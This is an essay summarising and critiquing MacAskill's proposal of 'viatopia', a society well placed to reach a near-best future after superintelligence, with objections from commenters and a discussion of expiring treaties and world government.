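In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a target for society as companies try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field). The target is viatopia, a stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future. It suits this uncertainty because society can aim for it even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like, just as people lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

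MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, and he thinks their record is terrible, since many past utopias now look like nightmares. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He likes much about that approach, but says we can't use it to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

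He lists wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe among the things any society would want, whatever its aims. He takes these from Rawls's primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. He adds conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, reflecting on their values and letting better arguments win.

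Viatopia is also a kind of sufficiency, in which a society needs enough of the means to continue well. People who reach it have reasons to keep going, and reaching it matters mainly because of where it leads. The positive thesis, by contrast, gives us more than instrumental reasons to bring people up to the threshold.

MacAskill's precise definition is that a viatopia has an expected value of at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Imagine two societies, one settled and one open. In the settled society, everyone has enough and nobody can ever change anything. Its future is certain to be worth 0.3 of the best. The open society still has some poor people. It has a 60 percent chance of a future worth 0.9, a 30 percent chance of one worth 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of extinction. Its expected value is 0.57, so it is a viatopia, while the settled society, at 0.3, is not. If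 a future worth 0.3 counts as OK, a follower of Maxipok would prefer the settled society, as would many sufficientarians.

MacAskill would presumably want to help the poor in the open society and reduce its risk of extinction. But his definition doesn't require either, so anyone who cares about deprivation for its own sake should add a guarantee that people have enough along the way. In a reply to his essay, a commenter named Simon suggested that competitive markets, with taxes to correct their failures, might be a route to viatopia. The philosopher Toby Ord answered that markets without failures guarantee only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, and that billions of people could still be poor. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be part of the plan.

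Other commenters doubted that we can recognize a viatopia. David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a good waystation than a good destination. The example of the lost travellers is a fair answer for goods such as peace and knowledge, which help with almost any aim, but a weaker one for good deliberation. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and thought we might need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy before society could reliably let the best arguments win.

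Two items on MacAskill's list are also in tension. He wants to preserve options, but he wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A society that protects everyone's freedom to change course has to stop people from taking that freedom away, and it may need something like a strong world government to do it.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest a partial solution: writing major treaties so that they expire unless renewed. The world government might have to seek renewal every thirty years. But its rulers would control the police, and perhaps the AI systems that counted the votes. On the figures above, governments should agree to a world government only if they were at least 80 percent confident that people could still get rid of it.
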